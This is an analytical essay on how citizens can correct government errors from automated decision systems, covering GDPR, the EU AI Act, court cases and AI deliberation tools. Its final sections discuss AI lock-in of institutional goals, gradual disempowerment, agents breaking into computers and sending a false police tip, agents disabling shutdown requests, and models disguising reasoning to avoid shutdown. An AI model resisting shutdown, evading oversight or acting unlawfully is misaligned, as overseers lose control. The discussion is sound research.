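Under the GDPR, an agency must tell people about decisions that a computer makes alone. Canada's directive requires departments to give notice even when a system only helps an official decide. The AI Act will require similar notice for high-risk systems. The US memorandum does not require notice, although the 2024 memorandum it replaced required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them.

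Public registers are meant to let journalists and campaigners see which AI systems governments use. The AI Act will require public bodies to enter their high-risk systems in an EU database. A supplier can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its system does only minor or preparatory work, but it has to register that conclusion. The omnibus removed the duty to summarize the reasons for it. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and campaigners will see only which exemption the supplier relied on.

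Existing registers have been far from complete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 70 public bodies had 433 AI systems, including experiments, and had entered only 5 per cent of them in the national algorithm register, which was not yet compulsory. In Britain registration was compulsory for central departments, yet Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, but when the federal audit office, GAO, checked 20 inventories in 2023, it found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15. These counts are one to three years old, and governments have added entries since, but they show that a system's absence from a register is poor evidence that it isn't in use.

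### Getting reasons

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

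This kind of explanation would quickly show Ines that the ministry had counted too much income. It would help less with a model that weighs hundreds of facts, since changing any one of them may not affect the result.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when an official made the final decision with help from a high-risk system. The omnibus did not change Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026, but it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. An agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right yet.

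### Getting a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it can apply to some systems that only advise a human decision-maker. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored them. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

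The same reasoning should apply to a benefits office whose clerks nearly always follow the computer. But the court set no threshold, so a ministry whose clerks change one result in a hundred can still argue that the clerks make the decisions.

British law now allows an agency to make a decision without "meaningful human involvement", provided it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", Inside Privacy reports. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, according to the law firm Wiggin, so disability claims should keep more protection than housing claims.

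Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. The ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement human involvement inconsistently, and it published draft guidance in March. Ministers can define "meaningful" by regulation, and a government short of staff might be tempted to define it loosely.

The EU might loosen its rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposed text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise draft from April that kept the prohibition and clarified that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This matters more to banks than to benefits offices, which usually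 rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

Canadian departments fill in a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels. A system may decide alone at the lower two, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The AI Act will require public bodies to give oversight of high-risk systems to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and suppliers must design the systems so that those people can override or stop them. The Act mentions automation bias but doesn't limit how many files a reviewer has to get through in a day, so it leaves much of Ben Green's objection to human oversight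 unanswered. The omnibus also weakened a more general duty to train staff, so employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### Challenging the result

A right to contest an automated decision is often only a right to ask the agency that made it to reconsider. The GDPR normally gives the agency a month to tell the person what it has done about the request, or up to three months if it is complicated, and British law sets a similar limit. Neither guarantees claimants an independent tribunal or continued payments while they wait. Any such protections come from each country's ordinary law on benefits and appeals.

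In the United States, the Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's property without due process, and a benefit that a person is already entitled to counts as property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Applying this test, the Court let the agency stop George Eldridge's disability benefit before holding a hearing. A cheap safeguard, such as printing the counted income on Ines's letter, would do well on the test, but a hearing before every reduction might not.

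Due process protections already extend to automated government systems. In 2019, a federal appeals court let unemployment claimants accused of fraud through Michigan's automated system, MiDAS, pursue their constitutional claims against officials. But the Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people already receiving a benefit.

The White House memorandum tells US agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but a claimant can't sue to enforce it.

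### Having the system stopped

EU data protection authorities can ban an agency from processing people's data, which would stop a benefits system. Under the AI Act, regulators will be able to order a dangerous high-risk system off the market, and a public body must suspend any such system it has reason to think poses a serious risk. Anyone may complain to these regulators, but they do not have to decide that person's case.

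The law bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and predicting solely from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime. Enforcement of the bans began in August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

A rights impact assessment is supposed to catch a bad system before it is used. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, a public body will have to describe how it will use a high-risk system, whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The body will have to notify the regulator of the result but will not need approval, and it will have no firm duty to consult the people affected. An assessment of Smart Check could have recorded every objection the Participation Council raised without changing anything. Agencies may also neglect to do assessments. The Dutch auditors found that public bodies had not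 assessed the risks of more than half of their AI systems.

The omnibus clarified that bodies enforcing fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain a system's documentation through the market regulator, which must respond without undue delay. They can then investigate a pattern that no single claimant could prove.

In the United States, an agency is supposed to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the memorandum's requirements on testing, monitoring and oversight. The agency's own chief AI officer, who may also be responsible for getting the agency to use more AI, can waive these requirements.

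Courts have stopped systems under older, more general law, without needing a law about AI. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud, because it was too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. In 2016 a federal judge found Idaho's formula for disabled people's care budgets too unreliable to satisfy due process. The South African judge who rejected the relief grant's database checks also relied on general law.

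### Police, borders and national security

The rules are weakest in areas such as policing, where the state can do people the most harm. A separate EU directive, not the GDPR, covers police work. It bans purely automated decisions with serious adverse effects unless a law allows them and provides at least for human intervention. In Britain, police may make such a decision without the usual safeguards if those would obstruct an investigation or endanger security, but a person must then reconsider it as soon as practicable.

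The AI Act treats many police and migration systems as high-risk, but agencies will register them in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. The EU's own large migration and border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Canada's directive, the US memorandum and the Council of Europe convention also make exceptions for national security.

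Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a smuggler could use a published list of warning signs to avoid detection. In a 2022 case about screening air passengers' data, the Court of Justice suggested a compromise. People must be able to understand how the screening works well enough to decide whether to go to court, even if they do not learn the exact criteria beforehand. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. A government may be able to avoid these requirements by labelling a system "national security".

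### Individual rights, collective controls or bans

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation was the remedy people needed. Individuals seldom have the time or knowledge to use it, and a fault is often visible only across many cases. They saw more promise in impact assessments and other checks that don't depend on a victim complaining.

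Experience with benefit systems largely supports critics who doubt that individual rights can correct a faulty system. Most people never appeal, and a successful appeal may leave the rule in place. But regulators can be underfunded or too close to the government, and a person with an enforceable right can act without their permission. Cases about one refused loan and one refused phone contract produced rulings that bind the whole EU, because the EU's Court of Justice published its reasoning and other judges must follow it. When Australia's tribunal rejected Robodebt debts, its reasoning was not published and other judges did not have to follow it.

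Supporters of bans think some systems should not exist, however good the appeals process is. A ban also spares people the work of objecting. But a ban on automatic decisions about ordinary benefits would also delay automatic payments.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the omnibus changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only postpone the problem. EU lawmakers partly agreed, calling the burden heavier than expected. A small town that wants to pay housing benefit faster may give up when it sees the paperwork, and its tenants will wait longer for their money.

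Lawmakers could reduce the time spent on review by requiring human review only for decisions that go against someone. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, refuses 2,000 and needs 15 minutes to review each. Reviewing everything takes 2,500 hours, while reviewing only the refusals takes 500, and the other 8,000 households get their money immediately. The office would need random checks to find wrong payments, and it would have to count a partial award like Ines's as a refusal.

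### The links that the law neglects

The law is most developed in the middle of the correction chain, where someone already suspects a mistake and wants the decision explained or reviewed. It does much less for people who don't suspect a mistake, and little for those who never applied because the form was online.

The AI Act is also not meant to cover simple software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's division by 26 would probably fall outside it. The GDPR would still apply to such a formula, but the AI Act's registration and impact assessment requirements would not.

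Changing the rule after a successful challenge depends mostly on a court or regulator choosing to act. The requirements for repairing harm are weaker still. People can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the GDPR, but none of the rules described here requires an agency to find everyone affected by the same fault and pay them back.

The law barely covers aim errors. An impact assessment would test whether the limit of 750 on rents discriminates or breaches a right. If it does neither, the ministry can legally keep pricing cleaners out of the city centre, and only a political decision can stop it.

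## Can AI help citizens find and challenge government mistakes?

The law helps Ines most once she suspects a mistake and knows how to contest it. An AI assistant could help her get that far. Suppose her letter states only that she will receive 150 this month. From the published formula, the assistant can work out what income the office must have used:

counted income = (900 − 150) ÷ 0.3 = 2,500

Ines earns 2,000. The extra 500 could be somebody else's wages, but it also matches a transfer from her savings, so she can ask about both possibilities. The assistant could then draft her appeal and list the bank statements she needs.

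AI can also search public records that nobody has time to read. In 2016, Brazilian volunteers started a program that checked congress members' expense claims. It posted suspicious claims, such as restaurant bills too large for one person, on Twitter, and some members paid money back.

### An assistant for every citizen

Andrew Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* takes this idea much further. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, compares AI to the printing press because printing made information easy to get and AI makes it easy to analyse and understand. He wants every citizen to have an AI delegate that follows council meetings, flags decisions that affect its owner, comments on proposed rules and tracks what representatives do between elections. It could also claim benefits for people who never applied.

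Hall cites research in which closer newspaper coverage was associated with better-informed US voters and harder-working legislators. The comparison with AI assistants is encouraging but inexact. Everyone in a district can read the same newspaper story, so the legislator knows what voters have learned from it, whereas private assistants might each tell their users something different.

Hall acknowledges that present agents have faults. In one of Hall's experiments, an AI recommended shareholder votes much as professional advisers did, but small changes in a proposal's wording could flip its recommendation. AI companies also control the delegates, so nobody can be sure that one would pursue a complaint against its own maker. Hall, who discloses paid advisory work for Meta and two other firms, thinks researchers can solve these problems by starting with low-stakes trials. The essay proposes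 a research programme and gives no example of a delegate getting a government mistake corrected.

### The Habermas Machine

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, would rather have AI help people reason together than act for them. A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, and public hearings favour confident people with free time. Language models could translate, prompt people to examine their own views, and summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per participant. People would still write the arguments and draw the conclusions.

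The best-known experiments on this idea used the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. Members then ranked the most promising drafts, criticised the winner and received a revised version.

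In 75 groups, one participant also wrote statements as a human mediator. The other participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals.

Group members also moved closer to agreement. After people used the machine, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average. For scale, if four members of a group agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the lead is 60 points. The lead did not grow when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

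The researchers then recruited a group of 200 people that matched the British population for three weekly online sessions. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. The sessions were a research exercise, so no public body had to respond.

The model the machine used is now several generations old, but the newer trials are much smaller. *Agora* (2026) found in an experiment with 44 students that an AI tool improved their ratings of how well they themselves considered other perspectives. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used a tool for exploring what people say at council meetings. The share who correctly answered a question about how the meetings work rose from 53 to 74 per cent, which should help anyone who wants to object. The share who felt that local government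 heard them rose from 28 to 46 per cent. That result is less clearly good, because reading other people's comments does not make a council listen, and people who already feel heard may not insist on an answer.

### Did anyone have to respond?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for judging how much power a public consultation has. At level 1, the consultation only informs the authority, which is free to decide what to do with the result. At level 2, the authority must carry out the result unless it uses a set procedure to amend or veto it. At level 3, the result is binding.

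Taiwan has some of the longest experience with online consultation. After students occupied parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China, volunteers worked with a minister to create vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws. It used Pol.is, software that lets people write short statements and vote on other people's, but not reply to them. Pol.is uses statistics to group people who vote alike and show which statements have support in every group. In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute between Uber and taxi drivers. People on both sides wanted insured and properly registered drivers, and the government adopted rules along those lines in 2016. By the project's own count, more than 80 per cent of the 26 issues it had discussed by 2018 led to government action. But vTaiwan stayed at level 1, because ministries did not have to bring it questions or follow its conclusions. They later used it less.

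Taiwan's official petition site, Join, requires the responsible ministry to answer any petition that 5,000 people sign within 60 days. In 2017 someone used the site to complain that the tax-filing software was almost unusable. The finance ministry invited the critics to workshops and redesigned the software with them. The correction chain worked as it should in this case, although the ministry's willingness to work with its critics mattered more than any AI.

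The state programme Engaged California began with the Los Angeles fires of 2025. The state invited more than 3,000 affected residents to take part, and they cast 3,977 votes on policy options, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. In an opinion article, Marino and Weinberg say the resulting plan is "visibly shaping decisions", for example on burying power lines. Jeffery Marino runs the programme, so an outsider should check that claim by tracing each decision back to the plan.

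In May 2026 California opened a consultation on AI and jobs to every resident. The governor ordered departments to use its findings "to the extent practicable", which leaves each department to judge what is practicable. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) describes the report published in October, in which people most wanted AI companies to answer for the harm they cause. A bill to make the programme permanent, California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), would require an annual report that includes what became of the previous year's consultations. Officials could still ignore a recommendation, but they would have to leave a record of doing so. The bill passed the Assembly in May and went to a Senate committee in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Office of Data and Innovation* (2026).

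### Organised publics and power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think this debate has the wrong focus, an argument Farrell summarises in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. Researchers who want to use AI to improve democracy often imagine a representative sample of citizens reasoning politely together. Such a group can tell a government what the public might think, but the public has not authorised it to decide anything and cannot hold it to account. The group has usually dissolved before most people learn its conclusions. A government can therefore ignore those conclusions when they are inconvenient.

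They argue that democracy in practice is a struggle over power and resources. Parties, unions, churches and movements last long enough to bargain and to make trouble for officials who break promises. The activists who changed how US agencies tested AIDS drugs had this staying power.

When the United States revised its method for allocating donated kidneys, patients, donor families and doctors argued over how to weigh age, urgency and time on the waiting list. They eventually produced a formula that many of them praised. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that this took 20 years and suggests that AI could make such consultation much faster. It probably could, and patients died while the process went on. But during those years the participants also became a community that knew the formula and could object if it went wrong, and an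 AI that finished the job in a weekend would not create such a community.

AI could also help organised groups. A tenants' union could use it to compare 150 members' letters and trace them to the same rule, then take the evidence to a lawyer or a journalist. But private assistants might weaken such groups. If tenants can each win their own appeals with an assistant, fewer of them have a reason to join the union, and the rule stays in place for everyone who did not appeal.

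### What summaries leave out

Only one person may have noticed that a rule is faulty, so it is very important that AI summaries preserve unusual objections.

The Habermas Machine represented minority views well. Where group members disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of the group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. By contrast, Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which ordinary AI summaries systematically under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the contributions. The Habermas Machine had two advantages that a ministry lacks when it pastes 10,000 responses into a chatbot: its developers had trained it to write statements everyone would approve of, and members could complain about a draft before it became final.

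Even a good AI mediator may be designed for the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics' arguments that a system built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation. For example, everyone in Ines's city might endorse a statement that says rents should be fair but doesn't mention the 750 limit.

This problem gets worse as groups get larger. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of at most five, and they acknowledge in their 2026 paper that people already find it hard to check a summary of 1,000 opinions. They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one remained.

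Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 residents object to the savings rule, that residents are seated at random tables, and that a statement mentions an objection only if at least two of the ten texts it summarizes do. About three tables' statements will mention the objection, and it has less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching the final statement. The layers let anyone see where the objection disappeared. But those table statements are more useful for correction than the final one, so officials should have to read them too.

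### More complaints, and longer ones

If AI makes complaining easier, more people will complain. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 per cent from 2,264 the year before. The office attributes the rise partly to AI tools that direct people looking for help to the Ombudsman. Inquiries rose by only 19 per cent, from 415 to 492. Many of the new complaints may have fallen outside the office's powers, or it may have lacked the staff to pursue them. Still, some of the 77 extra inquiries may concern mistakes that would otherwise have gone unreported.

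The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales received 4,507 complaints in 2025–26, up 27 per cent, but the increase could be due to worse services rather than better chatbots.

Some complaints written with AI are also of poor quality. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which handles disputes with banks and insurers, received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent on a year earlier. In Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*, the authority says that complaints written with AI sometimes contain irrelevant or inaccurate material, or legal arguments that do not apply. In Britain, HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes letters to hospitals that run to dozens of pages and include invented information. The law firm CMS, which advises organisations that receive such letters, says in *Addressing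 the challenge of AI-generated complaints* that dealing with them often takes staff away from their main work.

Longer complaints can strain an office more than additional ones. For example, an office with 1,000 staff hours a month can resolve all 500 complaints it receives if each takes two hours. If AI raises the number of complaints to 600 and the time for each to three hours, the office can resolve only 333, a third fewer than before. People who wrote half a page themselves may lose the most, because their short complaints wait in the same queue as the long ones.

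### When AI reads what AI wrote

An office overwhelmed with letters will want an AI to summarise and rank them. People will then notice which phrases get a quick reply, perhaps "risk of eviction", and their assistants will start to include those phrases. The office will adjust its system, and the assistants will adapt again. Hall could flip an AI's recommendation by rewording a proposal, so a sorting system can probably be manipulated in the same way. Each round favours people with better assistants, and eventually a letter may pass from one machine to another without any official learning what went wrong.

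Identity checks can stop one person from posing as many. Enríquez and colleagues report that some consultation platforms verify who people are but let them post under a pseudonym. Identity checks suit consultations better than complaints, because someone an agency has wrongly recorded as dead, for example, may fail its check. They also don't reduce the work of handling complaints when thousands of real people have a valid grievance.

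Choosing people by lot avoids the flood, because nobody can get into a random sample by writing in. Such a sample is good for learning what the public thinks of the 750 limit but poor at finding rare faults. If the savings rule harms 20,000 people among 30 million voters, a random panel of 200 voters has about a one-in-eight chance of including any of them.

Grouping is more promising for complaints, provided the office keeps every letter. If 6,000 tenants wrote about the savings rule, an investigator could settle the question once, and the letters would still show the dates and amounts needed to repay each tenant. California took a similar approach when it used AI to sort more than 2,500 ideas from state employees. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift voices of California state employees*, researchers wrote the categories before the AI applied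 them, and the team kept its instructions to the model so that others could audit them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a partner in the project, says decision-makers could trace recommendations back to individual comments.

The office should also check what the AI has put in each pile. If 60 of the 6,000 letters describe a different fault, staff who read 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A short form that asks for the decision, the date and the amount would save even more time, as long as it leaves room for an explanation. South Africa's relief grant ran into problems because its form allowed only set answers.

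### Which links has AI strengthened?

The evidence that AI helps is strongest for the first two steps in correcting a government mistake. People who used an AI tool learned how their council works, and AI has led people to an ombudsman they might not have found otherwise. AI has also clearly made objections easier to write, though some are worse as a result.

AI could strengthen or weaken the third link. It can summarize and group complaints so that a shared problem reaches someone with authority, as systems for collecting individual reports are meant to do, but it can also make letters longer, so that person may not read them. Whether the practice then changes has depended on officials. Taiwan's finance ministry chose to work with its critics, but better-written appeals would hardly have persuaded the department behind Robodebt. There is not yet evidence that AI can help secure remedies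 for people who were harmed in the past but never complained.

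## Could people still correct a government run by AI far more capable than they are?

Taiwan's finance ministry fixed its tax software because officials chose to work with their critics. Governments also listen because they need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and because voters in a democracy can dismiss them. If AI did most of the state's work, and did it far better than people can, the public might lose its ability to force corrections.

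### How a government's aims could become permanent

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that such AI would make it possible to fix an institution's goals so firmly that almost nothing could change them later.

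They first argue that an institution could store an AI that had learned its founders' views in detail and consult it about new problems, instead of guessing what the founders would have thought, as people who read an old constitution have to do. It could keep several copies in different places and follow the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent.

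The institution would then give its work to AI systems that share its goal. A system that keeps learning might drift from that goal, so the institution could regularly return systems to a tested state and have unchanged copies supervise the experienced ones. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its goal for at least millions of years.

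Earlier regimes had no such protection:

| What has changed or ended regimes | Example | Why it might stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese policy shifted when leaders died | AI systems do not age, and spare copies survive accidents |
| New technology and values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A government far stronger than everyone else could keep its lead |
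| Coups and rebellions | Soldiers join an uprising or let it happen | Loyal AI would replace the soldiers |

Death may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. Loyal security forces would probably make a bigger difference, and they could be cheap. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, an AI that watched one person day and night would cost

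24 × 365 × 10 = $87,600 a year

Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, which would bring the cost down to somewhere between $300 and $15,000.

Finnveden and colleagues are least sure that developers can make AI systems loyal and keep them that way. They know of no decisive objection, but they can't rule out every cause of drift. If this fails, they think it more likely that AI systems with goals of their own would end up in charge than that politics would carry on as usual.

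The argument also depends on one institution having uncontested dominance, and no world government is in prospect. The three claim only that lock-in is feasible, and allow that hardly anyone may want it. But a national government could do great harm without lasting a million years. A regime that used loyal AI to survive for 40 years would still face foreign pressure and new technology, but it would last for the rest of Ines's life.

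### Elections without leverage

People could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that voting is only part of what keeps states responsive. States also depend on people's work, which gives the public influence even where nobody votes, since even a dictator needs police officers to show up for work.

Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. If a quarter of the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose about 20 billion. Now suppose AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, so that people contribute only 10 billion. The same strike would cost the government 2.5 billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to oil states, which can ignore citizens because they hardly need to tax them.

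Each step towards government by AI could look sensible. AI officials would be cheaper than human ones, work at night and take no bribes, and a country that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals. Elections would continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. The state would lose less by taking away people's rights than it does now.

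The limit on rents shows how a mistake could then last. Voters turned against the limit because the hospital could no longer find cleaners. If robots had cleaned the wards, there would have been no shortage, and voters might never have noticed that people like Ines were missing.

The argument has some historical support. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why elites agreed to share power. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and new taxes. Later, industry needed educated workers. Fear of revolt is a less well-supported explanation, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Von Knebel also expects AI to help autocrats process information, which has been one of their weaknesses. In 1959, for example, such help might have let China's leaders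 learn sooner that reported grain did not exist.

This evidence explains how people won the vote better than it predicts how they might lose its benefits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, but political parties compete hard for their votes. So votes seem to give people some influence even when the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs human soldiers, judges and tax inspectors, whereas AI might replace all of them within a generation. No country has been through that, so nobody knows how well elections would work afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

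### Who would refuse an unlawful order?

Officials and soldiers can protect the public by refusing an order. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised the case of a president ordering Seal Team Six, a navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the armed forces should be the final check in such a case. The president's immunity does not make the order lawful, and soldiers have a duty to disobey unlawful orders.

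Refusal works partly through numbers. Suppose that an illegal plan needs 200 people, and that each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent

If AI agents do most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the probability falls to about 10 per cent. If the agents are copies of one model, they don't restore the protection, because they will probably all comply or all refuse.

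Human officials are an unreliable safeguard, as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal showed. They rarely refuse to carry out a policy, especially when the harm comes from a formula. But a leader who plans a flagrant abuse has to allow for the possibility that they will refuse.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building this protection into the agents themselves. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principal (the person or body they act for) but not constrained by law. In a Lawfare article, they point out that such agents would not fear punishment and might be more competent than human henchmen. A law-following agent would refuse illegal actions even when they served its principal, much as human employees have their own duty to obey the law whatever their boss wants (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

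The proposal suits Sotomayor's example, where the order is obviously illegal. Robodebt would have been harder, because government lawyers doubted its legality but the Ombudsman accepted it. If an agent refused whenever a lawyer had doubts, governing would be nearly impossible, but an agent that waited for a final court ruling would have kept sending out debts until late 2019. Somebody has to choose a threshold between these, which gives them a good deal of power over the elected government.

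Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A law-following agent would also enforce the limit on rents, or a properly enacted law that weakened the courts.

Developers can't yet guarantee that their AI agents will obey the law. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' computers, and one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

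### Corrigible to whom?

An AI that refuses orders could be mistaken about the law, so people also need to be able to overrule it or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the standard account of this property, corrigibility, in 2015. As Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, summarises it, a corrigible AI

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button
- does not prevent anyone from pressing the button
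- does not cause anyone to press it
- makes sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too
- otherwise pursues the goal it was given.

This is difficult because an AI with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it after someone has switched it off or changed the goal. Hudson illustrates the problem with a simple computer maze. An agent has to reach a target, may receive a request to shut down on the way, and can take a detour to disable such requests. Suppose that arriving directly is worth 10 and arriving by the detour is worth 9. If the agent goes directly and accepts requests, it gets stopped half the time, so this choice is worth only 5. Hudson's solution pays the agent as if it had refused every request, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

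| Choice | Original reward | Hudson's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Disable requests first, refuse any that arrive | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept any that arrive | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and stopping if someone asks. This method worked in simulated mazes, and instructions based on the same idea sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down. But these tests were small, and a developer would have to apply the method correctly to a far more capable system.

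Hudson's agent accepts changes sent through "designated channels", and the mathematics holds no matter who controls the channel. A perfectly corrigible AI would let a president who controlled the channel change it to follow illegal orders. A law-following AI would resist that change, so it would not be fully corrigible. A government therefore has to decide whose corrections its AI should accept, and on which subjects.

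Commercial models already obey some parties before others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes one published set of principles under which a model obeys the platform first, then the developer who builds on it, then the user. If a ministry rented such a model, the model could put the supplier's instructions ahead of the ministry's.

Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must hold the authority to override a governing AI, and must be able to use it with the abilities they have. This rules out leaving the decision to "the public" in general, because the public can act only through some procedure, such as an election.

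### A disputed election

In a hypothetical country, AI agents publish election results, pay officials and control access to government buildings. After a close election, the official count puts the challenger ahead by 9,000 votes. The president alleges fraud and orders the agents to withhold the result. The legislature, where the president's party has a majority, declares the president re-elected. The highest court orders a recount in one region and forbids anyone to take office until it is finished.

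| The AI accepts orders from | What it does | How this could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Withholds the result | A president who has lost can use the state to stay in power |
| The legislature | Treats the president as re-elected | Politicians elected years ago can overrule the voters |
| The court | Waits for the recount | The judges may be slow, or loyal to the president who appointed them |
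| The voters, through the official count | Gives the challenger access | The count is what the two sides disagree about |

The orders conflict, so an AI that accepts correction from one of these authorities must resist the other three. In a country run by people, thousands of clerks, police officers and generals would each decide whom to obey. That is frightening and sometimes ends in violence, but no single order decides the outcome. If every AI agent follows the same rule, whoever wrote that rule may have decided years earlier which authority would prevail.

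The court has the best claim to direct the AI agents here, because the dispute is about what the law requires and judges have to give public reasons. It would be a poor choice for everyday government, though, because judges who could redirect any agent at any time would be running the ministries. A country could instead divide authority by subject, so that ministers direct policy, the legislature changes the law, the courts decide what is legal and the voters choose who holds office. That division works well for ordinary business, but in a disputed election the authorities disagree about where their powers end.

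The agents could also do as little as possible until the authorities agree. They would keep paying wages and benefits, preserve all records and refuse to take any irreversible step. But this would help whoever is already in office, so the rule would have to end the president's authority over the agents when the term ended, whatever the president claimed. It would also have to bind the people who update the agents, or a president who expected to lose could have the rule rewritten a week before the vote.

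### Can people still check advanced models?

These rules are of little use unless people can tell whether an AI is following them. One of the best ways to check so far has been to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

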